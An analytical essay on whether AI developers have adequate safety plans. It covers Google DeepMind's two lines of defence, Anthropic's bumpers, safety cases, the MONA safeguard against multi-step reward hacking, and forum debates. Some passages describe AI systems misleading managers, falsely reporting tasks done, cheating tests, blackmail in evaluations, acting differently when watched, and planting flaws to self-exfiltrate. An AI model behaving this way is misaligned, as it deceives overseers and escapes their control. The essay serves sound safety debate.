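*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's paper of April 2025, sets out two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train an aligned model, partly through amplified oversight, in which people use AI systems to help them judge another system's work. For example, if a model writes a program too long for anyone to read, a second model might point to the three lines that send customer records to an outside server, and a person would need to check only those lines. The first line of defence also includes robust training, which aims to make the model behave well in situations unlike those in training.

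The second line of defence limits the harm if the model is misaligned anyway. The company monitors what the model does and restricts what it can access. Similarly, a bank chooses honest staff and still requires two signatures on a large payment.

The paper covers systems that converse, reason, act on their own and learn new concepts, as well as some aspects of AI improving itself. It leaves goal drift and novel risks from superintelligence to future work. Goal drift means that a system's aims change over time, so a model that was aligned at the end of training might not stay aligned. A commenter on LessWrong read the passage as an admission that the approach does not extend to superintelligence. Shah, the paper's lead author, replied that as he remembered it, "novel risks" referred to dangers other than misalignment. He thinks the two lines of defence could extend to superintelligence, mainly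 through the first, although he expects problems he has not foreseen. He did not address goal drift in that reply, though it is clearly a form of misalignment.

One early reader on LessWrong liked the paper because Google DeepMind could adopt its measures quickly. But he thought that safety at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic depended less on the quality of the safety team's plans than on whether the company's leaders would accept moderately burdensome steps. The Index's reviewers had a related worry in 2026. Google DeepMind had extended its Frontier Safety Framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company, but the reviewers still could not tell which internal body could halt a deployment without its executives' agreement.

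Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an April 2025 essay by its researcher Sam Bowman, starts from the assumption that the first attempt to align a model may fail. The title refers to bowling bumpers, which let a beginner hit some pins with a throw that would probably have gone into the gutter. For AI, the bumpers are several largely independent ways to catch a misaligned model, such as examining its internal workings, trying to provoke it into bad behaviour, and watching it closely after release. If one of these finds signs of misalignment, developers go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. Bowman proposed this for early AGI systems roughly as capable as human experts.

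Of these documents, Bowman's essay comes closest to a contingency plan for a failure of alignment. Its weakness is that developers could keep trying new versions of a model until one sets off no alarm. If nine versions set off an alarm and the tenth doesn't, the tenth may be aligned, or it may be misaligned in a way the alarms miss. Independent alarms reduce this danger because a model would have to get past all of them, but developers would need good evidence that the alarms are independent.

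Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its work on security, alignment and other safeguards. The roadmap accompanies the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic withdrew an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. The Index's reviewers praised the policy for its relative detail and its commitments to outside audits, but wanted Anthropic to restore the pledge and replace verbal thresholds with numerical ones.

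OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, borrows an idea from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A railway operator, for example, might have to argue that its trains will stop in time on a wet track, and an inspector can then look for weak steps in the argument. A safety case for training an AI model would have to show that the training run itself is acceptably safe, before anyone decides whether to release the model. It could supply the proof of safeguards that OpenAI asked for two months later in its essay on limits to superintelligence.

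Set against three of the four senses of "plan", the documents look like this:

| Document | Roadmap | Contingency plan | End-state plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's *Approach* | Yes, for a single company | Limits harm from a misaligned model, but has no fallback if the research fails | No |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | No | Yes, tied to capability thresholds | No |
| Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* | In part | Yes, for a model that sets off an alarm | No |
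| Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | Yes, for a single company | Left mainly to the Responsible Scaling Policy | No |
| A safety case for a training run | No | In part, if a run cannot start without one | No |

The fourth sense, a shared plan, needs no column because a company cannot assign work to its rivals. The claim that companies have no plan is false of the three leading companies if "plan" means a roadmap or a contingency plan. It holds up much better if "plan" means an account of how the world gets safely to superintelligence and what happens afterwards.

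### Whether a plan must say what happens if it fails

Another LessWrong commenter argued that Google DeepMind had published an approach, the word in the paper's title, rather than a plan. He said a plan for AI safety would have to list the main things that might go wrong and deal with each. His example was amplified oversight. The paper has a section on it but does not estimate how likely the research is to reach a dead end or take too long. It also does not say what the company would do in that case, or whether it would then be too late for the world to pause AI development instead.

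Shah agreed with this reading of the paper and said he almost never calls it a plan himself. He thought anyone who claimed Google DeepMind "has no plan" would be misleading people, but he would not consider that person misinformed or wrong. He argued that nobody outside the field expects a plan to include the odds of its own failure. His example was the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. He had not looked it up, but doubted that it had a long section on what to do if deadlock in the United Nations prevented inspections.

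The commenter checked and found no such section, but replied that the Baruch Plan hardly needed one because everyone could see that if it failed, countries would return to a nuclear arms race. But he had little idea what Google DeepMind would do, or what Shah thought it should do, if amplified oversight fell short. He asked how anyone could judge the company's plan, or decide whether society should let the company carry it out, without knowing that.

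The Baruch Plan supports the commenter more than Shah in one respect. Bernard Baruch, who presented it, foresaw that a country might use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and he insisted that the veto should not apply in such cases. He named a likely way for the plan to fail and proposed a remedy, though he wrote no fallback for the plan as a whole. The plan still failed, because the Soviet Union would not accept it.

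Shah is right about ordinary usage. A family can plan a picnic without writing down the chance of rain. But people ask more of a plan when its failure would hurt others who had no say in it. If a town lets a company store chlorine beside a school, it will want to know what happens if a tank leaks, and most parents wouldn't accept "we'll work it out" as an answer. If AI is anywhere near as risky as its developers say, their plans should be held to the same standard as the chlorine company's.

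Google DeepMind could say what results it hopes to see from amplified oversight by what stage, which results would lead it to give up on the method, and what it would then do with models it could no longer supervise. This would take perhaps two pages and would not require a precise probability, which nobody could honestly give for such a research programme. It would also help with another commenter's request that Shah explicitly tell his company's leaders they have no plan for a misaligned superintelligence, so that they could make one or publicly cite the lack of one to argue against a race.

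### Whether the plan is to have AIs do the work

Critics suspect that every company's real plan is to have AIs do its "alignment homework". Shah denies this for Google DeepMind. As he remembered it, the paper's section on misalignment did not discuss AI-driven alignment research. The paper does mention such research among its background assumptions, mostly to say that if AI speeds up capabilities work, it could also speed up safety work.

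Shah compares using AI in alignment research to hiring people, which nobody would describe as his safety plan. There is a lot of work, and more workers can do more of it. He wants to hire the most competent people he can, including people more competent than he is. Some may be disruptive, and others may produce work that looks good only because their manager is bad at judging it. He thinks these risks are more serious with AI, but his basic attitude to using AI is the same as his attitude to hiring people.

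Shah also anticipated that critics might believe nothing else in the paper could work on powerful AI, which would in practice leave the company with only AI-driven research. He answered that a claim about Google DeepMind's plan is a claim about what Google DeepMind believes, and the company doesn't believe this. That is a fair point about language, but if the critics are right about the methods, the company will end up relying on AI to do the research whether it planned to or not.

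The longest reply came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who referred readers to *AI 2027*, his group's forecast, for more of his views. He took the comparison seriously but changed the numbers. In his version, a growing nonprofit hires ten thousand copies of one person, each thinking fifty times as fast as everyone else. The founders eventually want to retire and leave these employees in charge, but they don't want the employees to throw them out early or turn the organisation to some other purpose. If the founders choose badly and put the new employees in the personnel department, those employees will hire more people like themselves.

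Kokotajlo then described the new employees as versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Some fail tests in which the founders tempt them to blackmail a colleague, and word of the tests spreads, so later candidates know when they are being watched. By Kokotajlo's rough estimate, they seem to mislead their managers knowingly about two per cent of the time, for example by saying they have finished a task when they haven't. They also cheat on assignments more often than ordinary staff. The founders are still cheerful, because the new employees are helpful and the personnel department is improving with their help. Friends outside the organisation don't think the present employees are plotting, but they still fear that much cleverer ones will be later.

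Shah thought Kokotajlo was far too generous to human employees. People prepare for job interviews, flatter their bosses and mislead their managers, and they are better than AI at not getting caught. He was unsure about cheating, but thought AI was probably worse. Organisations cope with these faults well enough, and developers have many more ways to test and control an AI than a manager has with a person. He wrote that if these were the only problems with AI-driven alignment research, he would be optimistic enough to work on something else. He agreed, however, that the evidence so far should not make people feel much safer about AIs plotting against them, since current systems are too limited for their behaviour to reveal much.

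Kokotajlo answered that things do not go well with humans either. He said nonprofits often drift far from their original purpose as they grow, and staff who think fifty times as fast would make the drift much worse. Shah agreed that drift happens but did not see it as a massive risk, and said he had thought they were discussing whether AI would kill everyone. By then they had moved away from the original question. Kokotajlo had not shown that Google DeepMind's plan is to hand alignment research to AI, but he had given reasons to worry about any company that does so, whether it calls this a plan or merely drifts into it.

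Yudkowsky and Soares have a more basic objection to using AI to solve alignment, an idea they trace from OpenAI's disbanded team for aligning superhuman systems to Anthropic, where one of the team's leaders went. They think an AI able to solve alignment would have to understand intelligence so well that it would already be dangerous and capable of deceiving people. Developers would then have to tell its correct solutions from its mistakes and traps. Rejecting every proposal with a visible flaw would not help much, because the AI could keep producing new ones until they were too complicated for anyone to find the flaw. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the field can tell good plans from bad ones even now, when humans write all the plans, nobody is trying to fool anyone and there are years to think.

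Supporters of automated research reply that people routinely delegate work they could not do themselves, because checking work is often easier than doing it. A homeowner who cannot fix a boiler can still tell whether the radiators are hot. Researchers can similarly check some alignment research by running an experiment on its results or verifying a formal proof. Developers could start with this research and use what they learn to make AI trustworthy enough to do the rest. But the rest includes arguments about how a superintelligence would behave, which nobody can safely test on a superintelligence, so errors could go unnoticed until it is too late to correct them. Even an AI that is not trying to deceive anyone might produce conceptual work that is persuasive but wrong, especially if its developers are in a hurry.

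A commenter in the same discussion suggested looking past the word "homework" to how much of the research AI does, which can range from a little to nearly all of it. At one end, developers use an AI to watch another model for cheating, as they already do. Further along, an AI designs better algorithms to meet goals people have set. Beyond that, it makes progress on goals people can describe only loosely, such as making models more honest. At the far end, developers ask AIs to make sure the next generation isn't misaligned, while checking little of the work themselves.

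The commenter saw only two ways for a company to avoid the far end. Today's methods might keep working however capable AI becomes, so nobody would need to invent new ones in a hurry. Or people might stay closely involved in inventing new methods as the old ones fail, which would probably require AI development to slow down or progress to be easier to follow than many expect. He found both doubtful. He thought using AI for much of the work was frightening but probably part of the best course available, and he wanted companies that deny relying on it to state which of the two assumptions they are making.

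Shah partly answered this by saying that his paper's methods could extend to superintelligence, and he named amplified oversight and research into models' internal workings as the most promising. Amplified oversight uses AI to judge AI, so his answer still depends on AI doing some of the work. The important question for Google DeepMind is how much of that work its researchers will still be able to check, and what the company will do when they no longer can.

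## The reply that forecasting and adjusting is better than a fixed plan

Supporters of the adaptive approach doubt that Google DeepMind, or anyone else, can usefully answer that question yet. They would rather prepare for the next few years of AI and reassess as evidence comes in. Paul Christiano gave an early version of this reply in June 2022, and Rohin Shah has since defended a fuller one.

### What Christiano conceded and what he denied

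In agreement 18 of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano accepts that no current plan for aligning AI is particularly likely to work without a lot of changes along the way. He describes the field's approach as learning about alignment and improving the methods step by step if it turns out to be a real problem. If the problem is severe and comes quickly, he would rather have a clearer plan further in advance. People would still have to adapt, he says, but they would be much better off starting with something that looked workable on paper.

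In disagreement 26 of "Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer", Paul Christiano says he doesn't think surviving worlds have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky is looking for. He adds that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have an accurate picture of what successful plans look like in the real world, and that he sees no particular reason to defer to Yudkowsky on this.

These remarks are consistent because a plan can improve people's chances without being necessary. Suppose there are 100 worlds, and nobody in any of them has written a plan. In 80 of them, alignment problems appear slowly enough for people to fix them as they go, and 72 survive. In the other 20, the problems are severe and sudden, and only two survive. Nearly all the survivors are easier worlds that managed without a plan, as disagreement 26 would lead us to expect. Suppose also that a good plan would make no difference in the easier worlds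 but would raise the number of survivors among the harder ones from two to six. The plan would triple the chance of survival in the harder worlds, which are the situation agreement 18 describes, but the total would only rise from 74 to 78. If 80 of the worlds were hard instead, with the same survival rates, the plan would raise the total from 26 to 42.

The figures are invented, but they show that Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree on the value of a plan in a bad world and still disagree about how much the lack of one should worry us. Christiano thinks easier worlds contribute a lot to humanity's chance of survival, although his research focuses on cases where almost everything goes wrong.

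He also answers the complaint that every plan has holes. In disagreement 13, he says that Yudkowsky often objects to one version of a method, when future researchers will be free to choose a different one. A flaw in one version doesn't show that every version will fail. To predict whether a line of research will fail, a critic has to ask whether the objection will still be hard to overcome once people know more.

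This is a good reason not to abandon a method just because its first draft has a flaw. But supporters of a hopeless project could use the same defence for years, since they can always say that somebody will find a better version. Christiano says he states most of his disagreements without argument. Disagreement 26 is a few sentences long and gives no example of a successful plan, so it is mainly evidence of what one experienced researcher believes.

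The dispute is partly about what a plan would have to contain. Yudkowsky often discusses a "pivotal act", a single step by a small group that changes the whole situation, such as using a powerful AI to restrict access to powerful computers. Anyone who thinks survival depends on such an act will want a plan that names it and explains how to carry it out. Christiano considers the idea misguided. He thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, for example by speeding up alignment research or by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, without any one contribution being decisive.

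Some of DeepMind's researchers had similar doubts that summer. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, posted on 12 August 2022, gives the anonymous opinions of eight members of the alignment team on Yudkowsky's list. They had discussed the list to work out which arguments worried them most and what those meant for their work. One of them wrote in the comments that most of the group thought a pivotal act was unlikely to be necessary and also objected to it in principle. They were speaking for themselves rather than for DeepMind. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is mainly of historical interest.

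That November, *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022) collected the survey and other posts by the team, including a review of the literature on threat models, which are accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe. The approach Shah later defended starts with thinking through such accounts.

### Shah's exchange on LessWrong

After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, a LessWrong commenter asked Shah whether he had a plan for a misaligned superintelligence. The commenter had seen the two lines of defence in the paper by Shah and colleagues and doubted that anything like them could handle such a capable system. Shah rejected the forum's usual notion of a plan and cited Christiano's disagreement 26. He said that if he personally had a plan, it might be to forecast capabilities and risks for some time ahead, work out how to address them, and repeat. He thought this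 should count as a plan if having AIs do the "alignment homework" did.

The commenter expected any large, important project to have a roadmap, and thought more detail would make it easier to check whether the roadmap was consistent and likely to work. Shah's loop looked to the commenter like a very vague roadmap, in which the company would work out its plan as data came in and rely on automated alignment research. The commenter urged Shah's team to fill in the details and see what difficulties arose at the level of superintelligence.

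Shah said that in his experience roadmaps suited moderate projects, perhaps up to ten person-years of research, but not large and complex ones. He pointed out that startups also try to do something new, yet the standard advice to them is quite different. His description of the loop was vague because he wrote it in a few minutes, and anyone who wanted detail could read the paper. But he had found that hardly anyone outside Google DeepMind cared whether the paper was consistent or likely to work. Some people dismissed it without reading it because they assumed nothing proposed today could work.

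The commenter then offered to bet that projects like the Apollo programme had roadmaps, and relaxed the definition to a list of problems and solutions to try, even if people might later discard them all. Shah agreed that his paper met this standard. The commenter had asked an AI to summarise the paper and saw nothing in the summary aimed at superintelligence. Shah suggested reading the ten-page executive summary or the part on amplified oversight, but doubted that either would change the commenter's mind, because the authors had not written the paper for such a reader.

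Shah didn't explain why larger projects should be harder to map out, but a plausible reason is that they have more steps that could turn out to be wrong. If each step depends on the one before and has a 90 per cent chance of still looking right when people reach it, the chance that every step will still look right is 73 per cent for a three-step plan and only 12 per cent for a twenty-step plan. A team that plans three steps at a time wastes much less effort on steps it will never take.

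However, neither the commenter nor Christiano, in agreement 18, was asking for a plan that would survive intact. Even if people expect to rewrite a draft, they can use it to find parts that don't fit together. The comparison with startups is also weak. The usual startup advice accepts that many startups will fail, because investors lose only money and founders can try again. The same tolerance would be unreasonable when a mistake could let a superintelligence take over.

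Shah's better argument is about the gap between the AIs a team can study and the AIs its safety methods must work on. He thinks the jump from AIs that cannot take over to AIs that can is much smaller than the jump from Gemini 3 to superintelligence. A team that writes its whole plan now has to reason across the larger jump. If it keeps adjusting the plan instead, it can study systems only slightly weaker than the first dangerous one before it has to rely on its methods.

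This argument depends on how much people learn from those weaker systems. Shah has since pointed out that a person can consistently think such learning is incredibly valuable and still expect too little of it to solve alignment. He believes Yudkowsky holds both views. If so, the two agree that researchers should learn by experiment but disagree about whether they will learn enough.

### Why Google DeepMind does not plan all the way to superintelligence

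Google DeepMind assumes that AI will improve fairly smoothly as developers add computing power and labour, so today's systems give some idea of what the next few will be like. Shah told Wiblin in a December 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours that his team's forecasts are often rough judgements in people's heads rather than formal exercises. The team doesn't try to foresee every problem that superintelligence might bring. Shah said it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have solved them all, or even to have a plan for solving them, because he is sure that nobody has identified them all.

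His example was an esoteric problem in anthropics, the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. On some theories, the right conclusion depends on who is drawing it, so a perfectly aligned AI and a human could see the same evidence and correctly reach different beliefs. People might then hesitate to let even an aligned AI do their research on such questions. This isn't a problem today, but Shah thinks it might become one before superintelligence arrives. He doesn't want to have to claim that he has identified every such problem and knows how to approach each one.

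The example answers people who demand complete foresight, but it is less useful against those who want a plan for the problems researchers have already identified. Everyone in the debate knows, for instance, that people may struggle to judge the work of an AI much cleverer than they are. A company can write down what it will do about that problem while admitting that others will surprise it, and those surprises would not be a reason to abandon the plan.

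Shah gave a more practical example of how quickly a sensible idea can become outdated. Two or three years before the interview, he said, many people wanted to add more writing about alignment to AI models' training data to make the models better at alignment research. Opinion has since nearly reversed. Researchers now worry that a model might learn from such writing to act like a malicious AI, or learn the details of the safeguards people plan to use on it. A company that had committed to the original policy would now be doing something its own researchers think is harmful.

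This argument is strong against binding promises about technique but weaker against a written plan that includes its reasons. If the plan had included the sentence "we are adding this material because we think it will make models better at alignment research", anyone who discovered that the material also taught models how to evade safeguards would have known which part of the plan to revise.

Wiblin suggested the company was thinking hard about its next model, a bit about the one after, and hoping the rest would work out. Shah thought this made his team sound more short-sighted than it is, since five years covers many models. His team can now learn a good deal by reading a model's chain of thought, and his median guess was that this would remain useful for about four years. The team was already considering what to do after that, and expected to rely more on broader measures to control what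 a model can do. He accepted "medium-term planning" as a description.

Astral Codex Ten also objects to relying on reaction, because events may move too quickly and, even if they don't, people who want to regulate or react have to know what they are aiming for.

Shah's approach has a modest aim. Asked why he didn't put slowing AI down first, he said that he wants to find out whether each next step in building larger models is safe. He thought that the steps so far had been safe and that at some point one might not be. A team can judge this without a picture of the world in 2040, just as a city's engineers can keep the river out every winter without deciding what the valley should look like in fifty years. But a series of sensible short-term decisions can rule out a better long-term choice. Each time the engineers raise the wall, more people build houses behind it, and after thirty years nobody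 will vote to turn that land back into meadow. Similarly, if companies keep taking the next safe step, the world could come to depend on AI so heavily that stopping is no longer practical.

### One pass of the loop

In his interview, Shah mentioned a paper that illustrates this approach, though he described it as underrated, not as an example of his planning. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which developers let an AI attempt a task and then reward it for doing well.

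The research begins with a forecast that, as developers train AI systems on longer tasks, the systems will take many actions before receiving a reward, allowing reward hacking in several stages. For example, an AI given a difficult programming task might first write tests that are too easy, then later write a poor program that passes them. Neither action would earn a reward on its own, and a person looking at the tests might not notice anything wrong.

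Suppose an AI writes both a program and the tests for it, and developers give it ten points if the program passes and none if it fails. If the AI cannot yet solve the real problem, its program will fail thorough tests, but it can still earn ten points by writing easy ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the final reward to everything that led up to it, so the AI learns to write easy tests.

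The safeguard is called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). Developers score the tests and the program separately, and the program's score has no effect on what the AI learns about writing tests. If the person scoring the tests can't tell easy ones from thorough ones, both might get seven points, so the AI gains nothing by making them easy. Many other safeguards depend on a supervisor being able to spot the cheating, but this one can remove the incentive to cheat even when nobody would have spotted it.

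The "non-myopic approval" is the supervisor's judgement of how much a step will help later. When an AI is running a business, for example, the supervisor judges whether the AI's proposed action is likely to make money and rewards the AI accordingly, without waiting to see whether the business makes money. The AI can help by explaining its reasoning.

Shah's colleagues then tested the method on existing language models and found that it worked. Shah said the basic idea was very old but that, as far as he knew, nobody had demonstrated it in an experiment before.

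The test also made it clearer how the method can limit an AI's ability. A brilliant move and a clever cheat can look the same to a supervisor who understands neither, so discouraging one will discourage some of the other. If people had trained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, by approving each move, they would have marked down some of the moves that made it better than any human. Shah thinks better supervisors, perhaps with AI assistance, could recover much of the lost ability, though probably not all of it. He also guessed that the method might improve the performance of current models, because the AI learns which steps were good, but it would need far more human feedback. The paper did not test this.

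When he spoke, companies had only recently begun doing much training of this kind, and he wasn't sure how serious the problem would become. He thought they might adopt the method if the problem became serious. The research had produced a tested safeguard at about the time it might be needed, which is what the adaptive approach is meant to do. The next round of research would have to deal with the limits of the supervisor, whose judgement matters more as the AI's work gets harder to understand.

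The example also slightly supports longer-range thinking. The researchers could respond in time partly because others had worried about the same problem many years earlier, when no AI was capable enough for it to matter. If everyone had looked only five years ahead, the researchers might have had no earlier idea to test.

### Acting on what the forecast shows

A forecast is useful only if someone acts on it, and Shah's team cannot block a model's launch. He told 80,000 Hours that its role is advisory. If he thinks something is wrong, he takes it to his manager, Anca Dragan, who also helps lead the later stages of training for Gemini. If she agrees, she can recommend against launching the model, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them both. Shah doesn't want a veto. He thinks it would be unhealthy for a safety team to treat its own company as an adversary, and sees his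 job as giving the people in charge the information they need to decide well.

Even a willing company can respond only so fast. A model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements, from following instructions to running quickly, and a change that makes it safer may interfere with several others. Shah said the company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. It can adjust filters outside the model more easily, but these don't solve every problem.

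The forecast must reach at least as far ahead as the time needed to respond. If a safeguard takes a year to build into the model, a warning three months ahead is no use unless the company is prepared to wait. Shah also accepts that AI could speed up its own development enough to compress years of progress into a far shorter time. A team forecasting five years ahead would then have much less time than it expected, and would need either faster responses or a company willing to pause.

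Shah would be alarmed if auditors caught a model trying to plant a security flaw so that it could later copy itself out of the company. He said this would change his mind a great deal, and many other people's too, although he wasn't sure it would ever happen. He did not say that the company would stop training. A contingency plan could settle whether to stop training beforehand, when nobody has a launch date to protect, and the company could still revise the plan every few months.

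### Whether companies should say that they have no plan

After Shah rejected the demand for a roadmap, the LessWrong commenter made an easier request. The commenter wrote that there might be good arguments for Shah's position, but that he should then say loudly and clearly, inside and outside Google DeepMind, that there is no plan or roadmap for a misaligned superintelligence.

This objection is hard to answer because it doesn't assume that anyone could write a good plan. A surgeon may be right to attempt an operation whose outcome nobody can predict, but has to tell the patient about that uncertainty before the patient agrees to it. If it is impossible to plan for superintelligence, governments would want to know that before deciding whether to let companies build it, so the stronger Shah's case against long-range planning is, the more reason there is to tell them.

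Shah has already said much of this in public. His remark about hubris leaves little doubt that he doesn't claim to have a complete plan. But he made that remark more than an hour and a half into a podcast, after saying at the start that his opinions were his own, not Google's. A minister who learns that Google DeepMind has published more than a hundred pages on AGI safety could easily assume that those pages cover superintelligence.

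The safety report that accompanies a new model is a better place for the company to say this. Shah described such a report as a good megaphone for anything he wants to tell the research community with the company's name attached, and said he had used one to draw attention to the value of readable chains of thought. The next report could explain in a short paragraph that the company prepares for risks up to about five years ahead, and that its researchers think some of their methods could extend to superintelligence but nobody has shown that they will. This would also avoid the bare claim that the company "has no plan", which Shah considers misleading.

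He might object that outsiders often ask companies for gestures that do nothing for safety, and he refuses such requests. But this one would take very little effort to meet, and it would give the people in charge useful information, which he describes as his own job.

He also thinks the main obstacle to a worldwide pause is that people don't agree AI is going to take over, and that good scientific evidence would do most to settle the matter. Admitting that nobody has a plan doesn't provide that evidence. A minister who already thinks alignment is easy could reasonably conclude from the admission that no plan is needed. It would matter more to a minister who thinks the danger is real but assumes the companies have it under control.

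The commercial difficulty may be greater, because a company that makes such a statement alone could look more reckless than a rival that has no better plan but keeps quiet. Shah generally prefers industry-wide standards to asking one company to act by itself. A government could follow that approach here by asking every company the same question and publishing the answers.

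## The reply that many separate efforts are better than one plan

If a government asked every AI company the same question, it would probably get several different answers. Some people in AI safety would welcome that. They think a field facing this much uncertainty should try many things at once, and they doubt that a single shared plan would improve its chances.

Nora Ammann, a technical specialist on safeguarded AI at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, took this view in a LessWrong discussion of Ben Landau-Taylor's essay *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025). She was puzzled by the idea that there could be a single safety plan. More and more people are realizing what AI progress implies, she wrote, so of course their reactions will differ and won't always fit together. She also questioned whether a single plan was desirable for such a complex and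 uncertain problem, but allowed that a little more coherence among safety efforts might help.

Her first doubt is political, since nobody can make all those people follow one plan. Her second is about the odds, and would apply even if everyone were willing to follow one. Whether she is right about the odds depends on how the separate efforts relate to one another.

### The essay Ammann was answering

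Landau-Taylor, who works at the research firm Bismarck Analysis, argues that people who fear extinction from AI, whom he calls "AI Doomers", have mostly helped to bring it closer. He says they have no agreed policies and share little beyond a belief that "Something Must Be Done". Some want laws that make AI models meet safety benchmarks, while others think benchmarks would make today's methods look adequate when they aren't. Some want export controls to keep the West ahead of China, while others want a treaty with China.

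Landau-Taylor thinks opportunists can easily exploit such a movement because it has no party line and no way to enforce one. His main evidence is the early history of the AI companies. DeepMind's first investor met its founder at an event run by the organisation that became MIRI. Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of machine intelligence inspired OpenAI's founding team, and Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Landau-Taylor expects the same to happen with governments. Once the United States believes AI is all-important, he says, it will develop AI for military purposes.

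However, Landau-Taylor does not ask for a central plan. He sees no good reason to expect AGI soon, and advises people who worry about it to make governments, universities and companies more competent in general, which would help whenever AGI arrived. So Ammann was answering a claim that the essay implies more than it argues. Other readers complained that the essay hardly mentions technical safety research. One wrote that people can bet on the whole ecosystem of nonprofits, university groups and company safety teams without picking the group that will succeed.

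### Several routes to success

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano gives two reasons for hope that don't depend on a central plan. The first, in disagreement 5, is that nobody needs to carry out a pivotal act. He expects aligned AI systems to make smaller contributions, such as using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if aligned systems had already found and fixed most of the security holes in the world's computers, a rogue system would have fewer to exploit.

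In disagreement 21, Christiano says that hopes about alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes could be enough. Worries can be disjunctive too, since there are many ways to fail. But he thinks this is truer of hopes, because people will certainly be trying to solve alignment, whereas AI systems trying to cause trouble will exist only if people have already failed at significant parts of it. A pessimist could accept this and remain pessimistic, since the fact that people will try several routes doesn't mean that any of them will work.

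Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, also argued against pivotal acts in June 2022. He agreed that the world needs a large change of course but thought it dangerous for one organisation to attempt the whole change. He preferred what he called a pivotal process, in which many institutions each do part of the work. His example was a kind of immune system for the internet. Computers everywhere would become much harder to break into, and devices around the world would send out electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in different countries.

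Critch thought a process would be safer because it could happen piece by piece. He also thought it would be easier. A company that planned to act alone would frighten its rivals, who might hurry to act first, and it would have to employ people willing to break into other people's property and ignore national borders.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices and what would happen to a country that refused to let anyone monitor its computers. Another critic objected that every extra participant adds a step that can fail and makes flaws in the plan harder to spot.

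Dividing the work among many institutions doesn't make any of it optional. If twenty countries install Critch's devices and one refuses, a rogue AI can run in the country that refused. His process therefore has only one route to success, despite its many participants, and he admitted that it would require solving a great many coordination problems. Christiano's routes are alternatives, so if one fails, the others can still succeed.

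### When any one effort is enough

A town that expects a flood might have five roads out. The residents need only one to stay open, so it makes sense to maintain all five if each road floods independently of the others.

The same reasoning applies to AI safety if its approaches are substitutes, meaning that any one would be enough. Suppose there are five approaches, each with a 20 per cent chance of working, and that the failure of one doesn't change the chances of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 67 per cent. These figures and the ones that follow are only illustrative.

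A planner who moved everybody onto the best approach would have to raise its chance of success from 20 per cent to more than 67 per cent to do as well as the separate efforts. More staff can speed up an approach that is basically sound, but they can't do much for one that rests on a mistake, and nobody yet knows which approaches are mistaken.

The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) is an early version of this argument. It says people working on AI safety need to hedge their bets and look out for dangers nobody has thought of. It describes MIRI's research as somewhat controversial but useful, because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

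*Foundational Beliefs* (2026), a LessWrong post, applies the idea to politics. China may or may not invade Taiwan, and a president may face a friendly or a hostile Congress. An international treaty to pause AI might be an excellent idea in some of these futures, but it isn't realistic if the United States and China are at war. Rules that make companies disclose more would help in many futures, while methods for checking compliance with a pause would be vital in some and irrelevant in others. The post concludes that no single fixed plan could work well in every future, and that people with different expertise vitally need to work in different places.

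The post also predicts that AGI will come soon, and that the decisions that settle humanity's future may well be made within four years. This strengthens the case for starting several projects at once, because a group that waited to see which future arrived might have no time left to prepare for it. But it also means that each project has to be nearly ready by the time it is needed, since five half-finished treaties would be no better than none.

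### When the efforts share a weakness

The five roads are much less useful if they all cross the same low bridge.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is hard in a way that defeats all five approaches, and that otherwise each approach has a 40 per cent chance of working. Each still has a 20 per cent chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one works falls from 67 per cent to about 46 per cent. Adding more approaches of this kind can never raise that chance above 50 per cent.

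This is a reason to look for a different kind of approach, not to put everybody on one. A single approach would struggle to match the 92 per cent chance that the five together have in the easier worlds. A sixth approach with the same weakness would raise the total from 46 per cent to 48. An approach with only a 10 per cent chance, but the same chance in hard worlds as in easy ones, looks worse on its own but would be a better addition, because it would raise the total to between 51 and 52 per cent.

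Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, studied how far real alignment techniques share their weaknesses. They start from defence in depth, the engineering practice of using several protections so that people stay safe if some fail. Suppose one technique fails one time in a hundred, and ten others each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, they will all fail together only one time in ten billion. But if they always fail together, the risk is one in ten, which is ten times the risk of relying on the single better technique.

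Dung and Mai compared seven safety techniques with seven conditions that might make a technique fail. The techniques included training a model on people's ratings of its answers, having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, and adjusting the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty. The conditions included AI suddenly becoming much more capable, and developers being unable or unwilling to bear the "safety tax", the money or performance given up to make a system safe. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses, although they also found notable variation.

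Dung and Mai's analysis was theoretical, and they say that nobody can be certain how techniques will behave in new circumstances. It also left out monitoring and other ways to limit the harm a misaligned model can do. These measures work differently from training, so they may well fail under different conditions. The two lines of defence in Google DeepMind's paper are probably less alike than two training methods would be.

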